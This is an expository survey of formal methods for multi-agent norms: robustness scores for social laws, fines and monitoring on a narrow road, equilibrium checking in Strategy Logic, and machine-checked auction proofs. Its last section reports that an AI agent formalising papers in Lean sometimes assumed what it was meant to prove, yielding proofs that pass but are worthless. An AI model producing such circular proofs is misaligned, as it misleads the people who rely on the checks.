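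The model is a stochastic game, a concurrent game structure in which the agents' joint action determines the probability of each next state and each agent receives rewards. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Each agent also has a default policy, usually to do nothing. The calculation has four steps.

First, each agent i gets a single-agent projection, which is the same world with every other agent following its default policy. Only agent i makes choices in it, so it is a Markov decision process, a type of problem for which standard algorithms find the best policy.

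Second, the algorithm solves the projection. The expected total reward of the best policy is E_i. Fernandez and colleagues call it the guaranteed utility, but they point out that nothing guarantees it once other agents act, and it serves as the benchmark. The solution also shows which actions are optimal in each state s, namely all those that maximise

R_i(s, a) + γ Σ P_i(s, a, s′) V_i(s′)

where R_i is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P_i gives their probabilities in the projection, and V_i is the value of continuing optimally from there.

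Third, the algorithm constructs a worst-case decision process for agent i. All the agents are active again, but in each state they may use only actions that are optimal in their own projections. A single controller chooses among these actions for every agent, including agent i, to minimize agent i's reward. The result is F_i. The controller can only break ties, so it has no choices to make if each agent has just one optimal action in every state.

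Finally, the law's score comes from the agent that loses the largest share:

α = min_i F_i / E_i

Suppose agent 1 would earn 10 alone and at least 6 with others present, while agent 2 would earn 8 alone and at least 6 with others present. The ratios are 0.6 and 0.75, so α is the smaller, 0.6. Each agent is then guaranteed at least α × E_i, which is 6 for agent 1 and 4.8 for agent 2. A designer who has calculated α already knows that agent 2 will earn at least F_2 = 6, a higher guarantee than 4.8.

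For this result, Fernandez and colleagues assume that each agent acts optimally in every state, including those it does not expect to reach. While an agent plans alone, the others never move, so any state in which they have moved has probability zero. A policy could be optimal in the projection and still prescribe absurd actions in such states, which are the ones that matter once all agents act. "Optimal" still means best if the others follow their default policies from then on, so a robot plans around another robot as if it were parked.

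In practice, standard algorithms compute V_i with a small error. The method therefore keeps every action that might be optimal given that error. This makes the worst case slightly worse, so the computed α is a lower bound on the true α.

### Swapping corners

The simplest example is a 2 × 2 grid. A blue robot goes from the north-west corner to the south-east, and a red robot goes the opposite way. Each gets a reward of 1 for arriving. If they enter the same cell, they collide and neither gets any further reward.

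Without a law, blue and red can each go through the north-east or the south-west corner. Both routes are equally short, so both first moves are optimal. In the worst case the robots pick the same corner and collide, so F = 0 and α = 0. If each robot tossed a coin, they would collide only half the time, but α measures the worst way of breaking ties, regardless of its probability.

Now suppose a law allows only clockwise moves. Blue has to go through the north-east corner and red through the south-west, so they never meet. The route the law leaves open to each robot is as short as the one it closes, so each gets the same reward as it would alone, and α = 1.

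The ratio is undefined in this example if the robots start on the grid. In blue's projection, red does nothing and therefore stays in the south-east corner, which is blue's destination. Blue cannot arrive without a collision, so E = 0 and the ratio is 0/0. In their experiments, Fernandez and colleagues start both robots outside the grid and give them an action for entering it. The grid is then empty when a robot plans alone. A robot that arrives can leave the grid, so it does not block the other.

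The clockwise law also has to keep the robots moving. Once both have dropped in, each stands on the other's destination and plans as if the other will never move. If the law allowed standing still, that would seem to each robot as good as any other action, and in the worst case both would wait forever.

The experiments use grids of 2 × n cells. On a 2 × 10 grid, a robot that swaps corners has ten shortest routes, since it can change rows in any column, and α is low without a law. The law for these grids requires clockwise movement and lets robots change rows only at the far end, which raises α to 1 if every move succeeds. When two robots each stay in their own lane, α is 1 without any law. If moves can slip, α falls below 1 in all these cases, because even a robot that obeys the law may end up in the other's way.

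### Scores for costs

The definition of α assumes positive rewards, but the experiments use costs of 1 per step and 100 per collision. Suppose a trip costs 10 alone and 50 in the worst case. Then F/E = −50/−10 = 5. A higher ratio now means a worse result, so taking the minimum selects the agent whose cost rises by the smallest factor. For costs, the ratio must be inverted to E/F, which is 0.2 here, so the trip can cost at most 10/0.2 = 50. Fernandez and colleagues mention that a similar definition would work for costs but don't write it out. Their graphs show α between 0 and 1, which fits the inverted ratio.

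Even then, α depends on the penalty the designer sets for a collision. If the penalty were 1,000, the same robots under the same law would get a much lower score wherever crashes are possible. Two laws can therefore be meaningfully compared by α only if the rewards are the same.

### When driving slowly helps

A law can also raise α by making everyone worse off. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a 10-mile-per-hour speed limit for autonomous vehicles. The cars would rarely disturb each other, but each would achieve little even on an empty road. A designer should compare laws by what an agent is sure to get, α × E. A law with α = 1 and E = 4 guarantees 4, while a law with α = 0.6 and E = 10 guarantees 6.

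A second set of experiments tests this with two speeds. A fast move costs 1 but may slip into a neighbouring cell, while a slow move costs 2 and always succeeds. The slow-driving law bans fast moves. If fast moves never slip, the law is useless in every scenario. The table shows the law's effect on the guaranteed cost when fast moves succeed 60% or 80% of the time.

| Scenario | Effect of the slow-driving law |
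|---|---|
| Parallel lanes, same direction | No difference |
| Separate lanes, opposite directions | Lower cost |
| Swapping corners under the clockwise law | Lower cost on short grids, higher cost on long ones |
| Swapping corners without the clockwise law | Higher cost, with no gain in robustness |

Without the clockwise law, the main problem is that robots may choose conflicting routes, which driving slowly does not prevent. With the clockwise law, the only danger is slipping. The disadvantage of moving slowly grows with the length of the trip, which probably explains why the benefit disappears on long grids. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that a more complex law might do better, such as one that requires robots to slow down only when another is nearby.

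### Agents outside the guarantee

α covers only agents that obey the law, as does the effectiveness check for the two trains. Adversarial robustness does not cover rule-breakers either, because its obstructive agents take only legal actions.

The guarantee also excludes agents that anticipate one another. A driver who sees another car approaching a narrow stretch may pull over, although stopping would make no sense on an empty road. A robot that did the same on the grid might avoid a collision or block a third robot, but α would reflect neither outcome because it covers only actions that are optimal for an agent alone. In this respect, α is narrower than rational robustness, which allows any plan that reaches the goal, however roundabout. As a partial remedy, Fernandez and colleagues propose including all actions within some margin β of the optimum. A large enough margin would cover a short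 wait but would lower α.

The calculation also requires an exact model of the probabilities and rewards. Planning alone reduces the number of actions an agent must consider, but each state still describes all the agents at once. Checking a law can therefore take far too much computation even if following it is easy. The experiments use two robots.

Nir and Karpas argue that agents have a good reason to obey a robust law, because an agent that cares only about reaching its goal cannot gain by breaking a law that guarantees it will get there. This argument fails if agents also care about time. On the grid with two columns and three rows, a robot whose goal is one cell behind it needs five moves to reach it legally but only one if it breaks the law.

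## Fines on a narrow road: what self-interested agents do under sanctions

A robot has a reason to break a traffic law if doing so saves it four moves. A designer who cannot make the illegal move impossible can still impose a fine for it. Whether the fine is large enough to deter the agents depends on their preferences, so the model now has to include payoffs.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road where the rule is to slow down and pull in to the edge. If both obey, they squeeze past each other and each get a payoff of 3. If only one obeys, the other drives through at full speed and gets 5, while the obedient driver ends up on the verge and gets 0. If neither obeys, they block each other and get 1 each. Every violator pays a fine f.

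| | Driver 2 obeys | Driver 2 violates |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 obeys | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − f |
| Driver 1 violates | 5 − f, 0 | 1 − f, 1 − f |

Without a fine, each driver does better by violating, whether the other obeys (5 against 3) or violates (1 against 0). Both therefore violate and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both obeyed. A fine f makes obeying better against an obedient driver when 5 − f < 3, or f > 2, and against a violator when 1 − f < 0, or f > 1. Obeying is therefore dominant, meaning better whatever the other driver does, exactly when f > 2. If both drivers obey, neither pays the fine.

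If a camera catches each violation with probability q, the expected fine is qf, and for a driver who cares about the average result, obeying is dominant exactly when qf > 2. The fine must exceed 10 if the camera catches one violation in five, and 100 if it catches one in fifty. A driver who owns only 50 cannot pay more than that, so for that driver q must exceed 4%, however large the official fine.

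A smaller fine still changes drivers' behaviour. If qf is 1.5, a driver gains by violating when the other obeys, but not when the other also violates. In the equilibria without randomisation, one driver violates and the other gives way. In another equilibrium, each driver violates with probability 2 − qf, which here is one half.

### A driver who ignores fines

Now suppose the fine is 3 and certain, but driver 1 does not care about fines, perhaps because an employer pays them. Driver 1 violates. Obeying is still dominant for driver 2, who obeys and gets 0.

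The proof still guarantees that driver 2 obeys, so the two never block the road, but it no longer guarantees that nobody violates or that an obedient driver gets 3. Driver 2 is worse off than with no fines, when both would violate and get 1. In Halpern's terms, the outcome in which both obey is 2-resilient but not 1-immune.

The authority can undo some of the harm by giving the fine to the other driver. Obeying is still dominant exactly when f > 2, and a fine of 3 returns the payoff of the driver on the verge to 3. This helps if driver 1 doesn't mind paying, but not if driver 1 has found a way to avoid paying.

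### Norms that rewrite the model

*Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2011) gives a general method for such questions. It adds two kinds of rule to a concurrent game structure. Counts-as rules classify certain states as violations, and sanction rules attach consequences to them. In the paper's example, a car parked without payment counts as a parking violation, and the sanction is a fine of 50 euros.

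Applying these rules changes which facts are true in a state. Because actions have preconditions, these changes can add transitions as well as delete them, whereas a social law can only delete them. For instance, an unpaid fine might stop a driver from renewing a permit but let the driver file an appeal.

Agents have preferences over whole runs of the system. Bulling and Dastani write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe a single run. Each agent has a ranked list of formulas, and a run is worth the number beside the first formula it satisfies. A driver's list might look like this:

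| What happens in the run | Value |
|---|---|
| The driver parks, never pays and never gets a fine | 3 |
| The driver parks and never gets a fine | 2 |
| The driver never gets a fine | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

Without the parking norm, the driver parks for free and gets 3. With it, parking for free leads to a fine and is worth 0, so the driver pays to park and gets 2. This calculation doesn't use the amount of the fine, so a fine of 5 euros would have the same effect as one of 50 unless the list distinguished between them.

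The designer may not know which preferences the agents have, so the method takes a set of possible preferences and an objective for each. A norm set implements the designer's objectives if, for each of these preferences, every Nash equilibrium leads to a run that meets the corresponding objective.

Bulling and Dastani give an example in which two agents each show heads or tails. If the coins differ, two facts, m₁ and m₂, become true. If both show tails, only m₁ does, and if both show heads, neither does. Under one set of preferences, agent 1 wants m₁ and m₂ to be true together at some point, and agent 2 wants m₂ to be true at some point. The designer wants m₁ and m₂ never to be true together. Without norms, the coins differ in every equilibrium, so the designer always fails. The designer then adds a norm that classifies the state with both facts as a violation, and a sanction that makes m₁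 false in that state. In the resulting equilibria the coins match, and the designer succeeds.

The rule works here as a ban, although it looks like a sanction. Under the paper's definitions, showing different coins would lead to a state that no longer exists, so the agents can't do it. A designer who wants a fine that agents can choose to pay has to check that the forbidden action is still available after the update.

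Norms in this framework can change any fact the agents care about, which gives the designer almost unlimited power over them. Bulling and Dastani therefore suggest limiting the facts that norms may change. To model an agent that ignores sanctions, the designer can then write its preferences using only facts that norms cannot change. If the driver's list above never mentioned fines, free parking would remain the best choice under any parking fine. Bulling and Dastani also suggest assuming that only some of the agents act rationally. The outcome is then a set of possible runs, and the objective would have to hold on all of them.

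Checking whether a given norm set implements the objectives is Π₂ᵖ-complete. To show that it doesn't, a program must find a combination of strategies that misses an objective and show that no agent could gain by deviating from it. Deciding whether any suitable norm set exists, which adds a search over norm sets, is Σ₃ᵖ-complete. For a social law that everyone obeys, deciding whether a suitable one exists is only NP-complete. These results apply to memoryless strategies. Bulling and Dastani (2016), in *Norm-based mechanism design*, place their later version of the framework at the same two levels of difficulty and add a language in which designers can write norms as executable programs.

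A designer who knows nothing about the agents' preferences can still calculate which sanctions a violation would incur. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in the *Journal of Applied Logics*, describe logics for stating that a group cannot bring about a bad state without incurring at least a given collection of sanctions, such as two speeding fines and a suspended licence. Checking such a statement is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory but possibly exponential time. Someone else must then judge whether any agent would accept those sanctions.

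### Who watches the road

A fine needs an observable violation, and some rules never produce one. For example, if a rule requires every driver to pay eventually, a driver who hasn't paid might still do so later, however long it has been, so a monitor can never report a violation. Alechina and colleagues call such a record inconclusive in their survey. If the rule sets a deadline, the violation occurs at a definite time, and the authority can fine the driver for it.

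The condition qf > 2 also treats q as fixed, but if the monitors are agents themselves, q depends on what they choose. Suppose a monitor pays 1 to check a driver and earns 50 for catching a violation, and the driver always meets obedient drivers. The monitor would lose money by checking a driver who never violated, and the driver would gain by violating if the monitor never checked, so in equilibrium both randomise. The driver violates with probability 1/50, which makes checking break even, and the monitor checks with probability 2/f, which makes violating break even.

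Raising the fine from 10 to 20 then halves the checks from 20% to 10% but leaves violations at 2%. To reduce violations, the designer has to raise the monitor's reward or make checks cheaper. A reward of 500 brings violations down to 0.2%, but a reward so much larger than the fine also gives the monitor and the driver a reason to stage violations and share the money.

*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) analyses systems in which the agents do the monitoring. If violations are accidental, its mechanism achieves perfect enforcement, and in equilibrium the agents monitor every action. If violations are deliberate, the designer can construct a mechanism with any equilibrium probability of violation above zero, however small. Fines do little to deter agents that can change identity at will, and the paper points out that agents in many open systems can leave and return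 under a new identity.

### In some equilibrium or in all of them

Suppose the camera records that somebody broke the rule but cannot tell who, so the authority fines both drivers. With a fine of 3, the payoffs are:

| | Driver 2 obeys | Driver 2 violates |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 obeys | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| Driver 1 violates | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Both drivers obeying is now an equilibrium, and so is both violating. A driver who expects the other to violate will be fined anyway, and can avoid the verge by violating too. Raising the fine does not help, because the driver pays it either way. One driver who ignores fines is now enough to make the other violate, which could not happen when only violators paid.

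Abate and colleagues use the name E-Nash for checking whether at least one equilibrium satisfies a formula, and A-Nash for checking whether all of them do. For the formula "both drivers obey", the shared fine passes E-Nash but fails A-Nash. E-Nash is a reasonable test if the designer can recommend an equilibrium and expects the agents to follow it. If nobody coordinates the agents, the designer needs A-Nash and a check that at least one equilibrium exists.

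*A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026), an Oxford doctoral dissertation, studies this kind of partial observation in general. A principal, who sets the incentives, sees only some of the variables the agents control and offers a contract that ties payments to those variables. Hyland asks whether some contract achieves the principal's goal in one equilibrium or in all of them, and requires that the principal be able to verify this.

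The suitable tool depends on which of the two questions is being asked. PRISM-games can check models with probabilities, such as a camera that misses some violations. But according to Abate and colleagues, its equilibrium queries cover equilibria with the highest total payoff. Under the shared fine, such a query would cover the outcome where both obey, worth 6 in total, and leave out the one where both violate.

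### Why these checks are so expensive

Equilibrium checks unavoidably take doubly exponential time in the worst case, because E-Nash and A-Nash are both 2EXPTIME-complete for agents with LTL goals. Abate and colleagues trace this to LTL synthesis, an older problem that asks whether one player can force a formula φ to be true whatever an opponent does. Their reduction gives the first player the goal φ and the opponent the goal "not φ". In an equilibrium where φ holds, the opponent cannot make φ false by changing strategy, so the first player's strategy guarantees φ whatever the opponent does. Some equilibrium therefore satisfies φ exactly when the first player can force it, so any program that solves E-Nash can also solve LTL synthesis.

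Checking whether a given set of strategies, one for each agent, forms an equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, no harder than ordinary LTL model checking.

The Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE) is a tool for solving E-Nash and A-Nash. The user describes each agent with an LTL goal and a list of conditional commands that specify how it may set its variables in a given situation. A run can be an equilibrium if, for every agent that misses its goal on that run, the other agents could still keep it from the goal after it deviated. Their threat to do so removes the agent's incentive to deviate.

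EVE represents such contests as parity games, in which two players move through a finite graph of numbered states, and the winner depends on whether the smallest number that keeps recurring is even or odd. Fast algorithms exist for parity games, but the ones EVE constructs can have doubly exponentially many states. Abate and colleagues report that EVE does well against other tools for the same task, and warn that simple algorithms would fail even on systems of very moderate size.

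### An equilibrium written as a formula

ATL can express that a driver has a strategy to get through, but it has no names for strategies. It therefore cannot hold driver 2's strategy fixed while varying driver 1's, which is what the definition of Nash equilibrium requires. Strategy Logic adds variables for strategies, and (1, x) means that agent 1 follows strategy x. If agents 1 and 2 have the goals γ₁ and γ₂, the pair (x₁, x₂) is a Nash equilibrium when both of these formulas hold:

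- ∀y [ (1, y)(2, x₂) γ₁ → (1, x₁)(2, x₂) γ₁ ]
- ∀y [ (1, x₁)(2, y) γ₂ → (1, x₁)(2, x₂) γ₂ ]

The first formula holds if x₁ achieves agent 1's goal against x₂ whenever some strategy y would. The second is the same condition for agent 2. If NE(x₁, x₂) stands for the conjunction of the two, E-Nash becomes ∃x₁ ∃x₂ [NE(x₁, x₂) ∧ (1, x₁)(2, x₂) φ], and A-Nash becomes ∀x₁ ∀x₂ [NE(x₁, x₂) → (1, x₁)(2, x₂) φ]. A designer can replace NE with another notion of stability, such as resilience to coalitions, without a new algorithm.

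These formulas treat a goal as either met or missed, but a driver may care whether the payoff is 3 or 5. Hyland therefore uses SL[F], a version of Strategy Logic in which each formula has a degree of satisfaction. In an equilibrium, no agent can then satisfy its own goal to a higher degree by changing only its own strategy. The incentives are numbers attached to variables in the model, and the designer asks whether some choice of numbers raises the objective above a given threshold in the equilibria. Hyland translates both checking and finding incentives into model checking for SL[F], for which algorithms already exist.

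### Taxes with a memory

A fine that works for a single encounter can fail when the same two drivers keep meeting. Suppose they meet every day forever, care about their average daily payoff, and pay 2.5 for each violation. Obeying is dominant on any single day, but the drivers could agree to take turns violating, and each could threaten to violate every day if the other breaks the agreement. Taking turns gives each an average of 1.25. A driver who broke the agreement would then face a violation every day and average at most 0, so taking turns is an equilibrium.

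Even a huge fine does not guarantee that agents never break the rules. When payoffs are averaged over infinitely many days, one violation on the first day does not change anyone's average, so an equilibrium can include it.

Hyland and colleagues call a tax static if it depends only on the current state and joint action, and dynamic if it can also depend on what happened earlier. They model a dynamic tax as a finite-state machine that runs alongside the game, and they show that dynamic taxes are strictly more powerful. On the narrow road, such a machine could charge a driver 6 every day after that driver's first violation. Anyone who ever violates then averages at most 5 − 6 = −1, while a driver who always obeys averages at least 0, so nobody breaks the rule in any equilibrium. A static tax could do this only if the state recorded past violations.

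The permanent tax is a harsh response to a mistake. It also gives a driver who has violated once no further reason to obey, because the driver pays 6 a day regardless. Keeping an ordinary fine above 2 for each new violation restores some incentive to obey.

Agents in this model put their goals before any saving, so no tax will deter a driver whose goal is to reach the hospital in time and who can do so only by violating the rule. If a legal detour also gets the driver there in time, a tax larger than the cost of the detour will deter the violation. More generally, a tax cannot stabilise an outcome in which some agent misses its goal but could reach it by changing its own strategy. A tax also cannot remove an equilibrium if every alternative open to an agent either leads to the same run or makes a successful agent miss its goal. Hyland's dissertation sorts equilibria by whether the principal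 can eliminate them, so a designer can find out which bad outcomes need something stronger than a tax.

*Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper on reactive systems like those EVE handles, uses restrictions instead. It looks for the lowest-cost norms that either create an equilibrium with the desired behaviour or rule out the equilibria without it. The cost can arise once, like that of a bollard, or every time the restriction applies, like a traffic officer's wages.

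### Promises that cost nothing

Payments can also reward the desired behaviour. *K-Implementation* (2011) considers an outside party that cannot change the rules or punish anyone, but can make promises of payment that the agents believe. Such a party can sometimes make the desired behaviour dominant without paying anything.

Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and get 3 each if they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both conventions are equilibria. An outside party wants everyone to keep right, so it promises 4 to any driver who does so while the other keeps left. Each driver then earns more by keeping right than by keeping left: 3 instead of 0 if the other keeps right, and 4 instead of 3 if the other keeps left. So both keep right, and the party pays nothing. The promise should stay below 6, since otherwise two drivers who share their money could profit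 by choosing different sides.

This works because keeping right was already an equilibrium. On the narrow road without fines, both drivers obeying is not an equilibrium, so the party would have to pay each obedient driver more than 2 at every encounter. A credible fine is much cheaper, because nobody pays anything when it deters both drivers.

The agents can also reward one another for obeying. Hyland studies games in which agents offer to transfer some of a limited resource, called energy, before play begins. If each driver on the narrow road promised the other 2.5 for obeying, obeying would be dominant for both, and the transfers would cancel out. But each driver would then like to offer slightly less than the other, so the offers must also be checked for stability. Hyland treats the offers as the first stage of a two-stage game.

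### Drivers with habits

All these results assume that agents work out which action serves them best and take it. The second half of Hyland's dissertation models agents for whom thinking takes effort. Its central formula, the Path Divergence Objective, balances an agent's expected utility against a penalty for moving away from its existing beliefs and habits.

A standard one-step model of this kind shows what happens to the threshold of 2. Let h be the probability that a driver violates out of habit, and let u(v) and u(o) be the payoffs of violating and obeying. The odds of violating are then

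h / (1 − h) × e^(β(u(v) − u(o)))

where β measures how strongly payoffs influence the driver. With β = 1 and another driver who always obeys, the probability of a violation is:

| Fine | Habit of violating half the time | Habit of violating 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 27% | 77% |
| 5 | 5% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

A fine of 3 makes obeying dominant, but the driver with the stronger habit still violates in about three encounters out of four. No finite fine brings the probability of a violation to zero. The designer can instead set a target, such as at most 1%, which requires a fine of about 6.6 for the driver with the weaker habit and 8.8 for the driver with the stronger one.

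Beliefs can weaken a fine in the same way. Hyland's simulations reproduce confirmation bias and the polarisation of attitudes by penalising agents for changing their minds. Suppose the fine is 12 and the camera catches 20% of violations, so the expected fine is 2.4. A driver who keeps believing it catches only 10% expects to pay 1.2, and violates. Hyland also models a principal who changes an agent's choice by directing its attention, without altering its values or beliefs. A roadside sign that shows the fine might do this.

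For several such agents, Hyland proposes Free-Energy Equilibria, in which each agent minimises its own Path Divergence Objective instead of maximising its payoff. A designer could ask the same questions about some or all of these equilibria, but would need to know the agents' habits as well as their preferences.

Hyland imagines an "incentive compiler" that would turn a description of a system and its goals into incentives, with a proof that they work. The dissertation's results suggest that such a program would need so much computation that it would be largely confined to small domains. Hyland adds that describing real people to it accurately is not currently feasible, and that somebody would still have to specify exactly which outcomes are desirable.

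## Auctions: machine-checked proofs that honest bids pay

To set a fine, a designer needs to know roughly how much a driver gains from a violation. Someone selling a painting has a similar problem, because only the bidders know how much it is worth to them, and they would all like to pay less. The second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, avoids this problem. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the highest of the other bids.

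Suppose the painting is worth 10 to one bidder.

| Highest rival bid | Honest bid of 10 | Lower bid | Higher bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Wins, pays 7, gains 3 | Gains 3 if it still wins, otherwise 0 | Gains 3 |
| 12 | Loses, gains 0 | Gains 0 | Gains 0, or loses 2 if it wins |

No other bid does better than 10 in either row. If winners paid their own bids, an honest winner would gain nothing, and the best bid against 7 would be just over 7, so the bidder would have to guess the competing bid.

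*An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2016) divides the general proof into four cases. Let v be the bidder's value and m the highest rival bid.

- The honest bid wins, and so does the alternative. The price is m both times, so the gain is the same.
- The honest bid wins, and the alternative loses. The honest bid gains v − m, which is at least 0, and the alternative gains 0.
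- The honest bid loses, and so does the alternative. Both gain 0.
- The honest bid loses, and the alternative wins. The honest bid gains 0, and the alternative gains v − m, which is at most 0.

Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, in the weak sense that it is never worse than another bid and sometimes better. The proof does not depend on rivals' motives, so they may be irrational or even Byzantine. They can still reduce an honest bidder's gain, for example from 3 to 1 by bidding 9 for no reason, but they cannot make the bidder lose money.

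The auction also has Nash equilibria in which the wrong person wins. Suppose the rival values the painting at 7 but bids 20, and the first bidder bids 0. The rival wins and pays nothing, and the first bidder would have to pay 20 to win, so neither can gain by changing their bid. The auction is certain to pick the right winner if everyone bids honestly, but not in every equilibrium.

### The proof in Isabelle

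The textbook proof that Kerber and colleagues started from works through bids below the true value but covers bids above it only with the words "by symmetric argument". Isabelle requires a full proof of every case. The resulting theorem holds for two or more bidders and all non-negative values. The main file has 185 lines, and five supporting files bring the total to 404. When both versions are compressed to remove differences in layout, a formal proof is typically about four times as long as its paper version. This one was only 1.1 times as long because the paper version was already unusually detailed. *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* (2013) had used the same theorem to test which proof assistants suit auction theory.

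A model checker can also verify the theorem if someone first reduces the possible bids to a finite set. According to Kerber and colleagues, Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos (2009) recorded only whether each bid was above, equal to or below the bidder's value. With this and one other simplification, the model checker SPIN verified the theorem for any number of bidders in a quarter of a second. But the researchers had to prove by hand that the simplified bids were an adequate substitute for the real ones.

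A theorem about the rules does not cover the software that runs the auction. In *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code*, Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2013) proved that, in an auction of several items at once, every valid set of bids leads to exactly one outcome, no item is sold twice, and no price is negative. They then used Isabelle to generate a program from an algorithmic version of the definitions. The proof that this version matched the textbook one was unfinished in 2013, but Kerber and colleagues report that it was complete by 2015. The code that reads bids from a website or database remains unverified. These proofs also don't address incentives, since an auction in which winners pay their own bids could have all three properties.

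### Prices for several items

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price rule to many items. A mechanism is a rule set that turns agents' reports into an outcome and payments. VCG chooses the outcome o* with the highest total reported value, and each bidder i pays

p_i = max_o Σ_{j≠i} b_j(o) − Σ_{j≠i} b_j(o*)

where b_j(o) is the value that bidder j reports for outcome o. The first term is the best total the others could have had without i, and the second is what they get with i present. Bidder i therefore pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. With a single item, this is the highest rival bid.

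If v_i is bidder i's true value, its gain is

v_i(o*) + Σ_{j≠i} b_j(o*) − max_o Σ_{j≠i} b_j(o)

Bidder i's report cannot change the last term. The first two terms add up to the total value of the outcome, counting i's true value and the others' reported values. If i reports honestly, VCG picks the outcome that maximises this total, so a false report cannot increase i's gain.

### Comparing two runs of one program

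A record of one auction might show that a bidder bid 10 and paid 7, but not what would have happened with a different bid. Truthfulness, the property that honest reporting is best, is therefore a relation between two runs of the same program. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, verify it in this form. They write a program that computes one bidder's gain and compare a first run, in which the bidder is honest, with a second, in which the bidder may report anything:

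- The bidder's true value is the same in both runs.
- The bid in the first run equals the true value.
- All other bids are the same in both runs.
- To prove: the gain in the first run is at least the gain in the second.

For the second-price auction, the program finds the highest rival bid m and returns v − m if the bidder wins and 0 otherwise. Since the other bids don't change, m is the same in both runs. Each run can end in a win or a loss, which gives the four cases of the paper proof. In the last case, an SMT solver would look for numbers with v ≤ m and v − m > 0 and find none.

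Barthe and colleagues use HOARe², a programming language designed for such comparisons. The designer annotates the program with the intended relations, the tool generates the formulas that must hold, and SMT solvers try to prove them. In 2015 the same six researchers had used it to verify two auctions for digital goods, which a seller can copy freely. One charges a fixed price to everyone who bids at least that much. The other splits the bidders randomly into two groups and charges each group a price calculated from the other group's bids, so a bidder cannot influence its own price. The proof compares two runs with the same random split, because if an honest bid does at least as well as any other for every split, it also does at least as well on average.

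The 2016 paper gives the first formal verification of VCG's truthfulness and then uses it in a harder proof. Finding the best outcome for VCG can take far too long, and replacing it with a faster approximate algorithm can destroy truthfulness. Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian (2011) found a way to restore a weaker form of it for any algorithm, if the designer knows the probability distribution of the bidders' values. Their method handles each bidder separately:

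1. It draws m − 1 imaginary bidders, called replicas, from the distribution and puts the real bidder's report in a random position among them.
2. It draws m further imaginary bidders, called surrogates.
3. For each replica and surrogate, it calculates the value that the replica could expect if the algorithm received the surrogate's report in place of its own.
4. It runs VCG to match replicas with surrogates, using these values as bids. The surrogate matched with the real bidder goes into the algorithm, and the bidder pays the VCG price.

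VCG makes honesty the best choice in the last step, provided the values from step 3 are right. Those values are calculated on the assumption that the algorithm's other inputs follow the original distribution. This assumption holds if the other bidders are honest, because VCG matches every surrogate with some replica, and the surrogate matched with a randomly placed bidder is a random draw from that distribution.

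The solvers proved all but three of the required formulas. Barthe and colleagues proved two of the remaining three in the proof assistant Coq. They proved the third, the fact about random draws, in another tool, EasyCrypt, by rewriting the program in small steps until only one draw remained.

The result is Bayesian incentive compatibility, meaning that bidding honestly is best on average when the other bidders are honest and their values follow the assumed distribution. The theorem about the second-price auction holds even if a rival bids irrationally, but such a rival violates an assumption of this result.

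### Checking and designing auctions in Strategy Logic

These proofs need annotations or manual steps. *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design* (Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2021) makes the check fully automatic with a version of Strategy Logic that includes numbers and knowledge. It models an auction as a concurrent game structure with one starting state for each combination of the bidders' values. Bidders know only their own values, and their strategies can depend only on what they know. One formula expresses that honest bidding is dominant, and others express that no bidder loses by taking part or that the item goes to whoever values it most. Model checking is PSPACE-complete for memoryless strategies, and the values and bids must come from finite lists.

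The method also handles auctions with several rounds. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody bids. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 1 and bidder 2 values it at 1/3, the price falls from 1 in steps of 1/3, and bidder 1 wins ties. In one equilibrium, both plan to bid immediately, so bidder 1 wins and pays 1. Bidder 2 can safely plan to pay three times its value because it will lose the tie. In another equilibrium, both wait until the price is 1/3, and bidder 1 wins. Maubert and colleagues count an auction as implementing an outcome if at least one equilibrium leads to it. By this test, the Dutch auction implements the rule that the winner pays its full value, although bidder 1 would much prefer the second equilibrium.

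In *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms*, Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues (2022) use a program to construct an auction. In one example, the designer partly describes an auction with a rising price, in which bidders can only accept or decline, and requires that, for every combination of values, some equilibrium gives the item to the bidder who values it most and leaves nobody worse off. The program starts with the highest possible degree of satisfaction and works down, so it returns the best available rules even when none meet the requirements perfectly. No algorithm can solve this problem in general, but theirs works if the number of actions is bounded or agents take turns. Solving the examples can take triply exponential time in the length of the specification. The logic is also deterministic, so it cannot express probabilistic features (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2023), such as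 splitting the bidders at random.

### Lean libraries and the meaning of a theorem

Two economics libraries for Lean, both called EconCSLib, appeared independently in June 2026. One, described in *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), has over 1,300 theorems and lemmas, including results for the second-price auction, VCG and Myerson's revenue-maximising auction. AI tools helped write the proofs, and researchers checked that the definitions expressed the intended economics.

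*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) uses a more automated approach, in which an AI agent translates whole research papers into Lean and writes the proofs. By July the agent had fully formalised 20 papers, and the library had almost a million lines of code, none written by Garg. The agent found small gaps and incorrect proofs in published papers but no fatal errors. The work on the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost about $16,000 at list prices.

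Garg reports that most errors occur in translating a paper's statements into Lean, a step that no proof assistant can check. Sometimes the agent assumed a claim it was supposed to prove. If a theorem meant to show that honest bidding is best in an auction also assumes it, Lean will accept the proof, but the theorem is worthless. A second AI model compares the Lean statements with the originals, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, and people have checked only a few of the statements.

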